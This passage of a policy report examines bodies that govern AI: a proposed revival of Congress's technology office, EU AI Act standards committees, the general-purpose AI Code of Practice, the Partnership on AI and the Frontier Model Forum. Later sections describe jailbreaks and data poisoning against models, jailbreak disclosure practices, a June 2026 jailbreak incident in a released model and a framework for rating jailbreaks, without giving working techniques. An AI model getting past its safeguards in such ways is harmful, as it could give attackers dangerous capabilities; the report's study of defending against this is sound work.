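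The old name is a problem too. The R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* reports that doubts about OTA's political baggage linger, particularly among conservatives. Bloomberg Government's *Reboot of Capitol Hill's Tech Squad Proposed by Bipartisan Group* says that an earlier bill by Representative Mark Takano, a Democrat, and Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, would have renamed the office the Congressional Office of Technology to "shed the baggage of the past".

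AI has given the office's supporters a new argument for reviving it. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million to restart it (Capitol Hill Citizen, 2025). *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) and *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* (Tudor, 2026) also called for its return. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026*, a draft bill, would instead make the GAO's existing technology office permanent, and the commission's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* would give Congress a science and technology adviser with a separate office.

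In late October 2026 Takano introduced a new bill for a Congressional Office of Technology, with one Republican and three Democratic co-sponsors. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the bill cites AI among its reasons and would require the office to answer questions within two weeks. This deadline addresses the complaint that OTA was slow, and quick answers might win the regular users OTA lacked. But two weeks is too short to assemble a panel of opponents and put a report through peer review, the process that made OTA's work trustworthy. The office would probably need to offer both quick answers and long studies, clearly labeled.

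The bill specifies no funding, and the $6 million that supporters last requested is less than a fifth of OTA's 1995 budget, adjusted for inflation. Similar bills expired in earlier Congresses, and this one will too unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Four answers, and an AI office for Congress

OTA depended entirely on annual funding from Congress. An AI body with a single government funder would be just as vulnerable, as CAISI's changes of leadership suggest. It would need multiyear funding and users who would object if it closed. It could improve on OTA simply by letting any member of Congress ask it a question and reserving some of the longer studies for the minority party.

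OTA answered to a board on which each party could block the other, and ultimately to whichever party controlled the budget. Under Takano's bill, OTA's successor could recruit scientists and engineers on leave for up to a year from universities, research groups or industry. Someone on leave from a lab would know how frontier models are built, but would also expect to return there. OTA's practice of putting opponents on the same panel would be a useful safeguard.

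The shared product was a report on options. For AI, such a report might compare mandatory testing before release, liability for harm and voluntary standards, and describe the likely costs and weaknesses of each. Under the 1972 law, a revived OTA could not test the models itself, so it would depend on CAISI, independent evaluators or the labs for results.

Members of Congress and companies could ignore OTA reports without penalty. OTA's board could, however, subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, which required support from both parties because the board was evenly divided. An AI office with the same power could legally order a lab to produce test records it had refused to share, but could not make the lab change anything in response.

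## Technical standards bodies and the standards for the EU AI Act

A technical standard is a specification that a recognized body adopts for repeated use, such as the dimensions of a plug or the steps in a safety test. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets broad duties for systems that could do serious harm and leaves most of the detail to standards. Following a standard is voluntary, but a company that wants to sell an AI system to European hospitals can't ignore one as easily as Congress could ignore a report from the Office of Technology Assessment. The private bodies that write the standards rely heavily on experts from companies that will have to comply with the Act.

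### National votes and rough consensus

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have one member per country, usually its national standards body. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes their joint committee on AI, SC 42, as the most active and best established in the field.

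Companies, universities and others join a national committee, which agrees on a national position and nominates experts to draft the text with experts from other countries. The drafters look for consensus, which for ISO and IEC means that no important interested party keeps opposing a point of substance. The countries then vote. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 participating countries voted, 21 in favour and nine against, the draft would meet the first condition but fail the second.

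The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's basic protocols, has no national delegations and takes no formal votes on its standards. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, and people take part as individuals even when an employer pays for their time. The group's chair decides whether there is "rough consensus", which means the group has addressed every serious objection, even if it has not satisfied everyone who objected. At meetings, chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against a proposal, to gauge opinion without counting votes. According to the IETF's guidance, five people in favour and a hundred against could amount to rough consensus, for example if a company had filled the room with people who had no technical argument.

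This gives the chair a lot of power, though the losers can appeal. The IETF also values "running code", meaning working software that uses the proposed protocol. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) credits the IETF's approach with letting diverse groups shape the internet's protocols. However, while engineers can test whether two programs exchange data correctly, no comparable test can determine how much bias in a hiring system is acceptable.

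### Why rivals share a connector but not a safety test

Companies usually adopt compatibility standards willingly because their products become more valuable when they work with everyone else's. They can have less incentive to adopt safety standards, because each company pays for its own testing but shares the benefit with others. For example, two companies might make devices that cannot connect to each other. Switching to a shared connector would cost each company $1 million, and each would gain $7 million in sales if both switched. A safety test would cost each company $6 million. Each company's testing would be worth $4 million to each of them, because an accident at either would frighten away customers of both.

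The table shows each company's gain or loss in millions of dollars, compared with neither company doing anything.

| | Connector: A | Connector: B | Safety test: A | Safety test: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both adopt it | +6 | +6 | +2 | +2 |
| Only A adopts it | −1 | 0 | −2 | +4 |
| Only B adopts it | 0 | −1 | +4 | −2 |
| Neither adopts it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If A expects B to switch to the connector, A wants to switch too. They may disagree over whose design to use, especially if one of them owns the patents, but once they agree on one, neither gains by abandoning it. With the safety test, each company is $2 million better off not testing, whatever the other does, so both free ride, like the three labs with their safeguards. Publishing a standard would not change that, but a fine of more than $2 million would, as would customers refusing to buy untested products.

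Networks adopted the basic protocols of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) without compulsion, since a network that cannot reach the others is nearly worthless. In 2000 the IETF also recommended that operators block outgoing traffic with forged return addresses, which attackers use to flood other people's servers. Blocking this traffic mostly benefits other networks, and some operators still don't do it. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) treats the internet as evidence that people can govern a technology for decades without a central authority, but also as a warning, because engineers have had to add security and privacy later.

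### How a private standard acquires legal force

The EU tries to change the incentives for following safety standards by tying the standards to legal duties. Since 1985, many EU product laws have set out essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. The AI Act applies this method to high-risk systems, which include AI used in education or critical infrastructure and AI that is a safety component in products such as medical devices. Providers of these systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, which the Act does not define.

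In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for the AI Act. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, according to Euronews (2025). They had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. Its experts write drafts in working groups, sometimes adapting ISO and IEC texts. Each draft then goes to a public enquiry, where people can comment through their national body, and to a formal vote of the national members.

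The Commission reviews the finished text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows this "harmonised standard" then has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume its system meets the legal requirements covered by the standard unless someone proves otherwise (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, *European AI Standards*, 2025). A provider can use another method, but it must then make the whole case for that method itself.

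Little research seems to explicitly call standards bodies boundary organizations. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) comes close, describing their standards as a bridge between abstract legal commands and practical application. CEN and CENELEC fit Guston's criteria fairly well. A harmonised standard is a standardized package, since it changes how engineers build a system and how authorities inspect it. The national members can vote a draft down, and the Commission can refuse to cite it. The European Commission told the EU's Ombudsman in February 2026 that seven of its officials were registered to follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers.

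In the same reply, the Commission said that it checks whether a standard fits the law but may not interfere with its technical content. This boundary is hard to maintain when the subject is fundamental rights. For example, some JTC 21 members wanted to reuse ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization. It treats risk mainly as risk to the organization, while the Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and rights. A company using the standard's definition could weigh harm to the public against its own profits. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 went through it line by line to see what could be kept.

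Standards can also fail by being too vague. *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025) finds that standards bodies avoid hard choices about values by keeping their texts general. The main European standard on trustworthy AI risked largely repeating the ethical and legal requirements it was supposed to make practical. For example, a standard that tells an engineer to define and document "acceptable" bias gives her very little help in deciding how much bias is acceptable.

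### Missed deadlines and a postponed law

CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's first deadline, in April 2025, and then an extended one in August. For *A peek into European standards making for AI*, Gornet and Herman (2024) attended committee meetings and interviewed 16 experts, who described a shortage of people to do the work and procedures that were hard to understand. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in its investigation *Bias baked in* (2025) that the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 alone delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year.

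In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and some standards could skip a stage before publication. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2025) describes a new calendar with strict time limits for dealing with comments. Those limits are likely to be hardest on people who do standards work alongside another job.

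EU legislators also postponed the duties, citing the missing standards as one reason. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, received its last approval at the end of June 2026. The rules for high-risk uses such as education now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the delay only gives the EU more time.

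CEN and CENELEC published the first of the requested standards, on quality management, in October 2026. The rest were still in development that month, according to the European Parliament's updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). Companies told Kilian and colleagues that they needed at least 12 months to put the standards into practice, about twice as long as the old timetable would have allowed. If all the other standards had appeared by the end of 2026, companies would have had 11 months before the first duties began, and any further delay makes the new timetable tight too.

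Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large technology companies of deliberately slowing JTC 21 down because they preferred to work through ISO and IEC. This is hard to verify, and a shortage of experts would explain much of the delay anyway. But companies that disliked the duties for high-risk uses did have an incentive to delay, and they have gained 16 months without those duties. The Commission could have countered this by preparing "common specifications", binding technical rules that it may write itself if standardization fails, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes. In February 2026 it said it had no plans to do so.

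### Who takes part, and what it costs

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the names or employers of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who appeared to be members.

| Group | People found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
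| Others | 29 | 20% |

Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American firms, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. The list is incomplete, since the Commission put the total at over 200. People who mention their committee work on LinkedIn also may not be typical.

The Commission cites a different figure, from a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may conflict less than they seem to, because an independent consultant could be classified as industry or as independent. Oddly, though, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory only two months earlier that industry still represented the majority. The questionnaire's results are on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot check how many people answered or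 how they classified themselves.

National committees matter more for the final vote, and a few publish their membership. Corporate Europe Observatory found that two of the 89 members of the British AI committee came from civil society, as did 4% of the members of the French one. A multinational can join the committee of every country where it has an office, which weakens the protection that separate national votes are supposed to give. One expert described people from seven countries voicing similar opinions before it emerged that "they all have the same line manager." An IETF chair could discount repeated opinions that added no new argument, but when countries vote, each vote still counts. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. They had to present the positions their national committees had agreed, but could still influence how those positions came across.

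Membership lists also don't show how few people do the work. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people follow it closely and at most five write the text. Gornet found that experts from large companies often work in teams, while academics and civil society experts struggle to find the time and money. Most of the experts in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) also saw prohibitive barriers to civil society participation, above all the time commitment.

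Participants usually pay a fee to their national body and cover their own travel. Even reading the existing standards can be expensive. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) reports a cost of about $2,500 for the fourteen AI standards that ISO had produced by summer 2022. The EU gives a total of about €4.2 million a year to four organizations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers, but this covers standards on every subject. The four can comment and draft but cannot vote on the final text.

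Even so, they have had some influence. The small-business organization leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the consumer organization has experts in every working group. Civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the drafts.

The Commission argues that industry has to be central because it has the technical knowledge and will be the main user of the standards. It also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because those rules would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. This is reasonable, but it is not a reason to avoid publishing who employs each expert. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (November 2026) found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press standards bodies to be more open.

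### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The standards for high-risk systems do not cover the duties of the labs that develop general-purpose models. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for these models. It relies instead on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote in much less time than the high-risk standards have taken.

The AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code of practice for general-purpose AI, nine months after the Act entered into force. The Commission appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs, among them the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. Almost 1,000 organizations and individuals expressed interest in taking part. The chairs published successive drafts, took comments and decided what to change. They finished the code on 10 July 2025,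 ten weeks late but three weeks before the duties for general-purpose models took effect.

The chairs could move faster than JTC 21 because they did not need the consent of national delegations or even of the companies. In this respect the process was more like the IETF's than ISO's. The chairs' job was also easier because they had fewer companies to consider and their text did not have to be precise enough to carry a presumption of conformity. Corporate Europe Observatory objected that model developers had workshops with the chairs without other participants. These workshops gave the developers privileged access to the chairs but did not let them veto the text.

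The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. Developers who sign it commit to assessing and reducing severe risks and reporting serious incidents. The list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French lab Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

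Meta still has to obey the Act. A company that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies, while one that does not sign has to show this by other means and can expect more questions. The Commission may also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when setting fines, which it has been able to impose on these developers since August 2026. But the European Parliament's researchers point out that only a harmonised standard can give a presumption of conformity. The Code therefore gives the labs less protection than a standard would, though it is the only protection of this kind available to them so far.

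### Who pays, who decides and what a company risks

Companies fund much of the work on European standards through their experts' time and their fees to national bodies. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that standards bodies also rely on charging for access to their documents. In 2024 the EU's highest court found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. Disclosure helps small companies, but it threatens income that does not come from participants. A body that sets AI safety standards would do better to publish them free of charge and pay independent experts with public money or a levy on labs.

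The standards bodies answer to their national members, which can vote down a draft, and to the Commission, which can withhold legal recognition. Civil society has no comparable veto. Giving the four funded organizations one joint vote would be a modest improvement.

The shared product is a standard that a company can use as a checklist and an authority can use to assess compliance. It works best when it specifies a test that others can repeat. This is difficult for frontier AI because a fixed test may be out of date within months. A standard could cover requirements that change more slowly, such as how much access an outside tester needs, and leave the specific tests to an AI safety institute that can revise them quickly.

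A company faces no penalty for ignoring a harmonised standard, but if it fails to meet the underlying duties, it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a large company, that is far more than most tests cost, so the law could make the safety test in the table much more like the connector. But companies can't be fined until the duties take effect, and legislators have shown they will postpone that date if the standards are late. Legislators could remove this reward for delay by fixing the date and having the Commission's own specifications ready to apply if the committee doesn't finish the standards in time.

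## The Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum

AI companies have set up their own organizations, whose founders decide who else may join, whereas European standards committees have to work with whoever the national bodies send. The Partnership on AI, which began in 2016, includes academics and campaigners as members and gives non-profits half the seats on its board. The Frontier Model Forum, which began in 2023, admits only companies that develop or deploy frontier models.

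The Partnership includes civil society groups but seems to have little influence over companies. The Forum's members are companies, and outsiders have little role in it, though they have more contact with it than its board's makeup suggests. Very little public evidence shows how much influence the Forum has over its members.

### Half a board for the non-profits

Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft funded the Partnership's early years with multi-year grants. Its bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profits, and the first board had six of each. Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* describes two further rules to stop companies from steering the Partnership's findings. Directors approve the overall research plan but have no say in a project's conclusions, and companies cannot earmark their main contributions for particular projects. Companies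 can still stop funding the Partnership if they dislike its general direction.

The Partnership on AI's *Annual report 2025* (2026) lists about 140 partners. They include the American Civil Liberties Union, UNICEF and South Korea's AI safety institute, as well as OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The report does not list Anthropic or xAI.

The Partnership mostly produces voluntary guidance. Its best-known framework covers synthetic media (images, audio and video made with AI). Other documents explain how to involve the people an AI system affects, how to collect demographic data for detecting discrimination, and how developers should document general-purpose models after release. NIST, the US standards agency, cited the Partnership's progress report on post-release documentation.

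The best evidence that members use the guidance comes from the synthetic media framework, for which 18 of its supporters, including Google, submitted case studies. These written accounts make it easier to check whether a company kept its promises. But each supporter wrote about itself, and the case studies do not show what the companies would have done without the framework.

### Why Access Now left

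Access Now, a digital rights group, joined the Partnership in about 2019. In its joining statement, *Artificial intelligence*, it said it hoped to "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harms to human rights. It resigned in October 2020.

In its resignation letter, Access Now complained that civil society had a shrinking role in the Partnership. It had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. It also found the Partnership's documents of little use, because members' views were so far apart. Access Now wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other technologies that enable mass surveillance. The Partnership had published an educational guide to facial recognition but taken no position on whether anyone should use the technology.

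A ban was unlikely to win broad agreement because Amazon and Microsoft, both members, were well-known sellers of facial recognition, while the ACLU and other members were campaigning against it. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* notes that both companies had paused sales to US police that June. The pauses came during the largest protests in the country's history, which suggests that public anger influenced the companies more than the Partnership did.

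Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, told VentureBeat that changing an industry takes time and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. As an early result, she cited Facebook and Microsoft joining a deepfake detection contest that the Partnership oversaw. She also believed that its work on fairness and transparency had influenced how companies handled those issues, but declined to name the companies. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most effect.

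Lyons was right that two years is not long, but entering a contest is a small step compared with changing a product, and nobody can check an unnamed example. The Partnership also rarely disclosed which members had contributed to a policy paper, so outsiders could not tell whether a company had argued for or against a recommendation. Access Now's letter is not conclusive either, because it gives one member's view after about a year, and that member wanted something a consensus body could hardly have delivered. Still, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation were members in 2020, and none appears on the 2025 list. Their reasons for leaving may have been quite different, but the Partnership now has fewer of the groups most willing to confront its corporate members.

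### Six companies and a missing advisory board

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Partnership is a charity, while US tax law classes the Forum as a business league, a category that includes trade associations. The Forum does not lobby, according to its *Our mission*. Its mandate is to identify good safety practices and support standards, advance safety research, and help government, academia, civil society and industry share information.

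Each member of the Frontier Model Forum has one seat on its board. Most of the directors listed in the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) work in policy or public affairs. The board includes no one from government, a university or a campaign group.

The Frontier Model Forum's founders planned to hear from outsiders through an advisory board. *Our purpose*, the Forum's launch text, promised a board with a "diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" within months. In 2024 the Forum's *Our mission* page still promised one, with members from academia and civil society. The Forum had removed the promise from that page by September 2026.

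To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. According to the Forum's *Membership* page as of 2024, the company must also have a safety review process that could delay or suspend a release, and commit to help fund the Forum's work for at least three years. All six members have published a policy for managing severe risks, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The Forum is not solely responsible for this, because leading AI companies also promised governments such policies at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

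### What rivals may tell each other

The Forum's members signed an agreement to share safety information in March 2025, after about a year of work by their experts and lawyers. The agreement is voluntary, so it permits members to share but does not oblige them to. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards. They include jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data.
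- Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. Members can tell each other who might be attacking, what methods they use and what technical traces they leave.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously in dangerous ways.

Antitrust law is one reason for keeping the list short. US law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and exchanging information can break that law if it helps them coordinate prices or product launches. For example, if one lab told another that its unreleased model could find software flaws that no earlier model could, the second lab would learn about a danger, but it would also learn what its competitor was about to sell and could change its own plans. Sharing a jailbreak would reveal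 much less commercial information. Information about capabilities is therefore probably the hardest of the three categories to share, although it may be what other labs most need.

The agreement deals with this by limiting what a recipient can do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out nine permitted uses, all for safety and security, such as improving safeguards, designing tests and detecting attackers. A lab could train its model to resist an attack that a competitor described, but could not use the same material to increase sales of its coding assistant. These limits protect trade secrets as well as competition.

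Labs can share technical warnings with fairly little legal risk. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An agreement among labs to hold back new models until all of them had installed an expensive safeguard would be much riskier, because it would limit what competitors could sell. Labs would probably want a new law or a regulator's approval before signing one. The Forum can therefore more easily help its members learn from each other than get them to agree to costly restraint.

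### Keeping shared warnings apart from official reports

In May 2026 the Forum argued that people confuse three ways of handling information about AI risks.

| | When it happens | Who is involved | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Continually | Labs, researchers and governments inform one another | Learning and prevention |
| Incident reporting | After an event that meets a set definition | A lab notifies an authority, usually because it must | Oversight |
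| Incident response | As soon as someone identifies an incident | The lab's own teams, with outside help if needed | Containing the damage and recovering |

A lab that discovers a new jailbreak before anyone has misused it can warn other labs through the sharing agreement. If criminals then use the jailbreak in a serious attack, the lab may have to report the attack to a government. Meanwhile, the lab has to block the attackers and repair its safeguards.

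The Forum wants to prevent a warning to other labs from automatically creating a duty to report. Otherwise, a lab's lawyers would probably advise it to keep quiet about near misses, and everyone would learn less. The Forum also wants narrow definitions of a reportable incident, so that officials do not miss serious cases among thousands of trivial ones. Both arguments are reasonable, but they also suit the Forum's members, who would have less to disclose. The Forum also recommends that companies subject to a reporting duty help define it. A government could keep warnings between labs separate from the duty to report and still write the definitions itself.

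The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting, as it told a NIST workshop that month. A body that receives confidential warnings has good reason for this, but it means nobody should treat the Forum as a substitute for a public authority that labs must notify.

### What outsiders can check

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them improve their models' safety. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop datasets and guidance for handling biology and cybersecurity questions whose answers could be used for research or for an attack. In May it described the first year's results as promising and said the agreement had led to concrete improvements across member firms.

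But the Forum gives no figures for any of this. Neither the progress update nor the May paper gives the number of warnings shared, the companies that sent them or the time it took to fix a flaw. Neither describes any improvement in enough detail for outsiders to test it, so they cannot verify the claims, which may well be true.

Some secrecy is necessary because publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers, but members could publish yearly totals without helping them. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) ask the Forum's members to use the agreement heavily and to reveal how much they use it. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several labs.

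They also explain why such a channel matters to researchers outside the labs. OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders to find jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but make them sign non-disclosure agreements. The agreements do not clearly allow a researcher to warn other developers, even if the same jailbreak works on their models. Other labs may then learn of the jailbreak only if the first lab chooses to share it. Labs outside the Forum may not hear of it at all, and some are hard to warn directly. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

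Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would assess reports of jailbreaks, notify every affected lab and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and publish data on how common and severe jailbreaks are and how quickly labs fix them. They point out that cybersecurity has had such a body, CERT/CC, since 1988.

### Sharing against copycats

The Forum's most publicized cooperation so far concerns distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors distilling their models in breach of the labs' terms of use, according to Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. In *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026),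 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, called the cooperation a strong first step.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* argues that copying is a safety risk because a copy can acquire a model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. This concern is real, but the labs also have money at stake. US officials have estimated that the practice costs American labs billions of dollars in profit a year. A lab gives up little by telling a competitor about a suspicious group of accounts, and doing so helps protect a market that the American labs share. This makes it more like agreeing on a common connector than paying for a safety test. Cooperation against copying is therefore weak evidence that a lab would also share a discovery that embarrassed it.

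### Amazon's warning about Fable 5

A harder case arose between two members in June 2026. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak in Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had released days earlier, and promptly told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then happened to mention it on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials sent him to the Treasury Secretary. The next day, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a related model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

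The dispute was about how much the jailbreak mattered. Officials thought it unlocked dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that every model tested could produce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government had no agreed scale to test it against.

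Neither account mentions the Forum's sharing agreement, though Amazon may have used it. Anthropic knew about the flaw before the crisis began, so a better channel between the two companies would not have prevented the crisis. The companies and the government lacked a common way to judge a flaw's severity.

Anthropic started drafting a framework with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating jailbreaks. The Forum has since released a first version for cyberattacks, described in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. The framework scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of task it unlocks, how easily an attacker could use it and how easily someone could discover it. A prompt already circulating online that works on the first try for many kinds of attack would rate very high, while a technique that takes an expert days and unlocks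 one task that weaker models can do anyway would rate low.

The scale could become a good boundary object because a lab can use a rating to decide which flaw to fix first, while an official can use it to decide whether to intervene. The Forum still has to test whether different people give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and it is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. Its announcement sets no deadline for fixing a severe jailbreak. It also leaves open who settles a disagreement between a lab and a government about a rating, which was the most important question in June.

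### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum also supports outside research through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme set up in late 2023. The money came from the Forum's four founding companies and from philanthropists, including the Packard Foundation and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round. In November 2025, it awarded a second round of $5.2 million to 11 recipients for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content.

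One grant helped SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, develop 322 questions that test whether a model can help solve practical problems in virus research. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can all use the questions, which makes them one of the clearer examples of work that is useful outside the member companies. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats.

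An outside organization, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first. The Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. The remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent problems. The fund is less independent now that the companies' own association manages grants for research that could embarrass them, although no one has shown that the Forum has favoured projects convenient for its members. The Forum could easily let a panel that its members cannot appoint or dismiss choose the grants. But the fund has at most around $3 million left after the two rounds, so its governance won't matter much until it receives new contributions.

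### The case for starting with a narrow club

The Forum defends its small membership on practical grounds. It argues that sharing depends on trust, which soon disappears if members fear that a warning will lead to a penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive loss. A narrow agreement also brings together the people in each company who repair models, and it is a better setting than a meeting of 140 partners for describing a jailbreak that still works.

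A small club can also discourage free riding by refusing to share with members that keep flaws secret. Suppose each of six labs finds one serious flaw a year. Warning the others costs the finder $1 million in work and embarrassment, and saves each of the other five $600,000. If all six share, each spends $1 million and gains $3 million, for a net gain of $2 million. A lab that keeps its own flaw secret saves $1 million, but loses the $3 million if the others find out and stop sharing with it. Free riding is harder to discourage when labs pay for safeguards, because they cannot easily withhold the benefit of a safeguard that prevents an industry-wide disaster.

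This works only if members notice which labs are withholding findings, which is hard because a lab that hides a flaw looks much like one that found none. Large cloud companies may help detect withholding if they test other developers' models, as Amazon did with Fable 5. The Forum's staff could also compare each member's contributions with independent researchers' findings.

The main objection to starting with a small group is that it may stay small. Three years after its founding, the Forum still described sharing information with other frontier companies and with governments as a plan, and its description of itself no longer mentioned the advisory board. Members have little reason to expand quickly, since each new company might leak a secret. Starting small is still the better choice for information as sensitive as jailbreaks that still work. But the founding agreement should have set a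 date for admitting other qualified labs and for giving safety institutes access to serious warnings. It should also have required the Forum to publish totals from the first year.

### Two bodies, four questions

Companies provided 53% of the Partnership's revenue in 2025, and philanthropies provided the rest. Members' fees cover all of the Forum's operating costs. Its operating revenue was $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in the next, or an average of $500,000 per company. Neither body has a sponsor that regulates its other sponsors, as the EPA does at the Health Effects Institute. Foundations come closest to that role at the Partnership, but they cannot compel a company to do anything.

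The Partnership's board gives companies and non-profits equal weight, so it formally meets all three of Guston's criteria. But the two sides do not depend on each other equally. Companies supply most of the money and decide whether to follow the guidance. The non-profits mainly supply credibility, and the Partnership loses only a little of it when one group leaves. Several rights groups acting together could exert more pressure, for example by announcing in advance what would make them all resign.

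The Forum is an industry association that does some boundary work. It answers only to its members and so fails Guston's third criterion, but it does have contact with outsiders. Outside biosafety experts take part in its working groups, it comments on government drafts, and its director has testified before a House subcommittee (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). Outsiders can advise the Forum through these contacts, but they cannot reject a director or withhold something it needs.

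The Partnership produces shared guidance broad enough for both a newspaper and a technology company to sign. The Forum's tests and ratings are narrower, so two people can more easily apply them to the same model and compare results. An organization that wanted to coordinate labs and governments would do well to produce tests and ratings like the Forum's and have a board like the Partnership's.

A company that ignores the Partnership's guidance risks some embarrassment. A member that ignored the Forum could lose access to other labs' warnings, which is a more serious threat, but there is no public record of the Forum using it. Neither body can fine anyone or stop a release. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 three of the Forum's members were planning a separate standards authority, which suggests that they did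 not expect the Forum to do that job.

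## Government AI safety institutes and their international network

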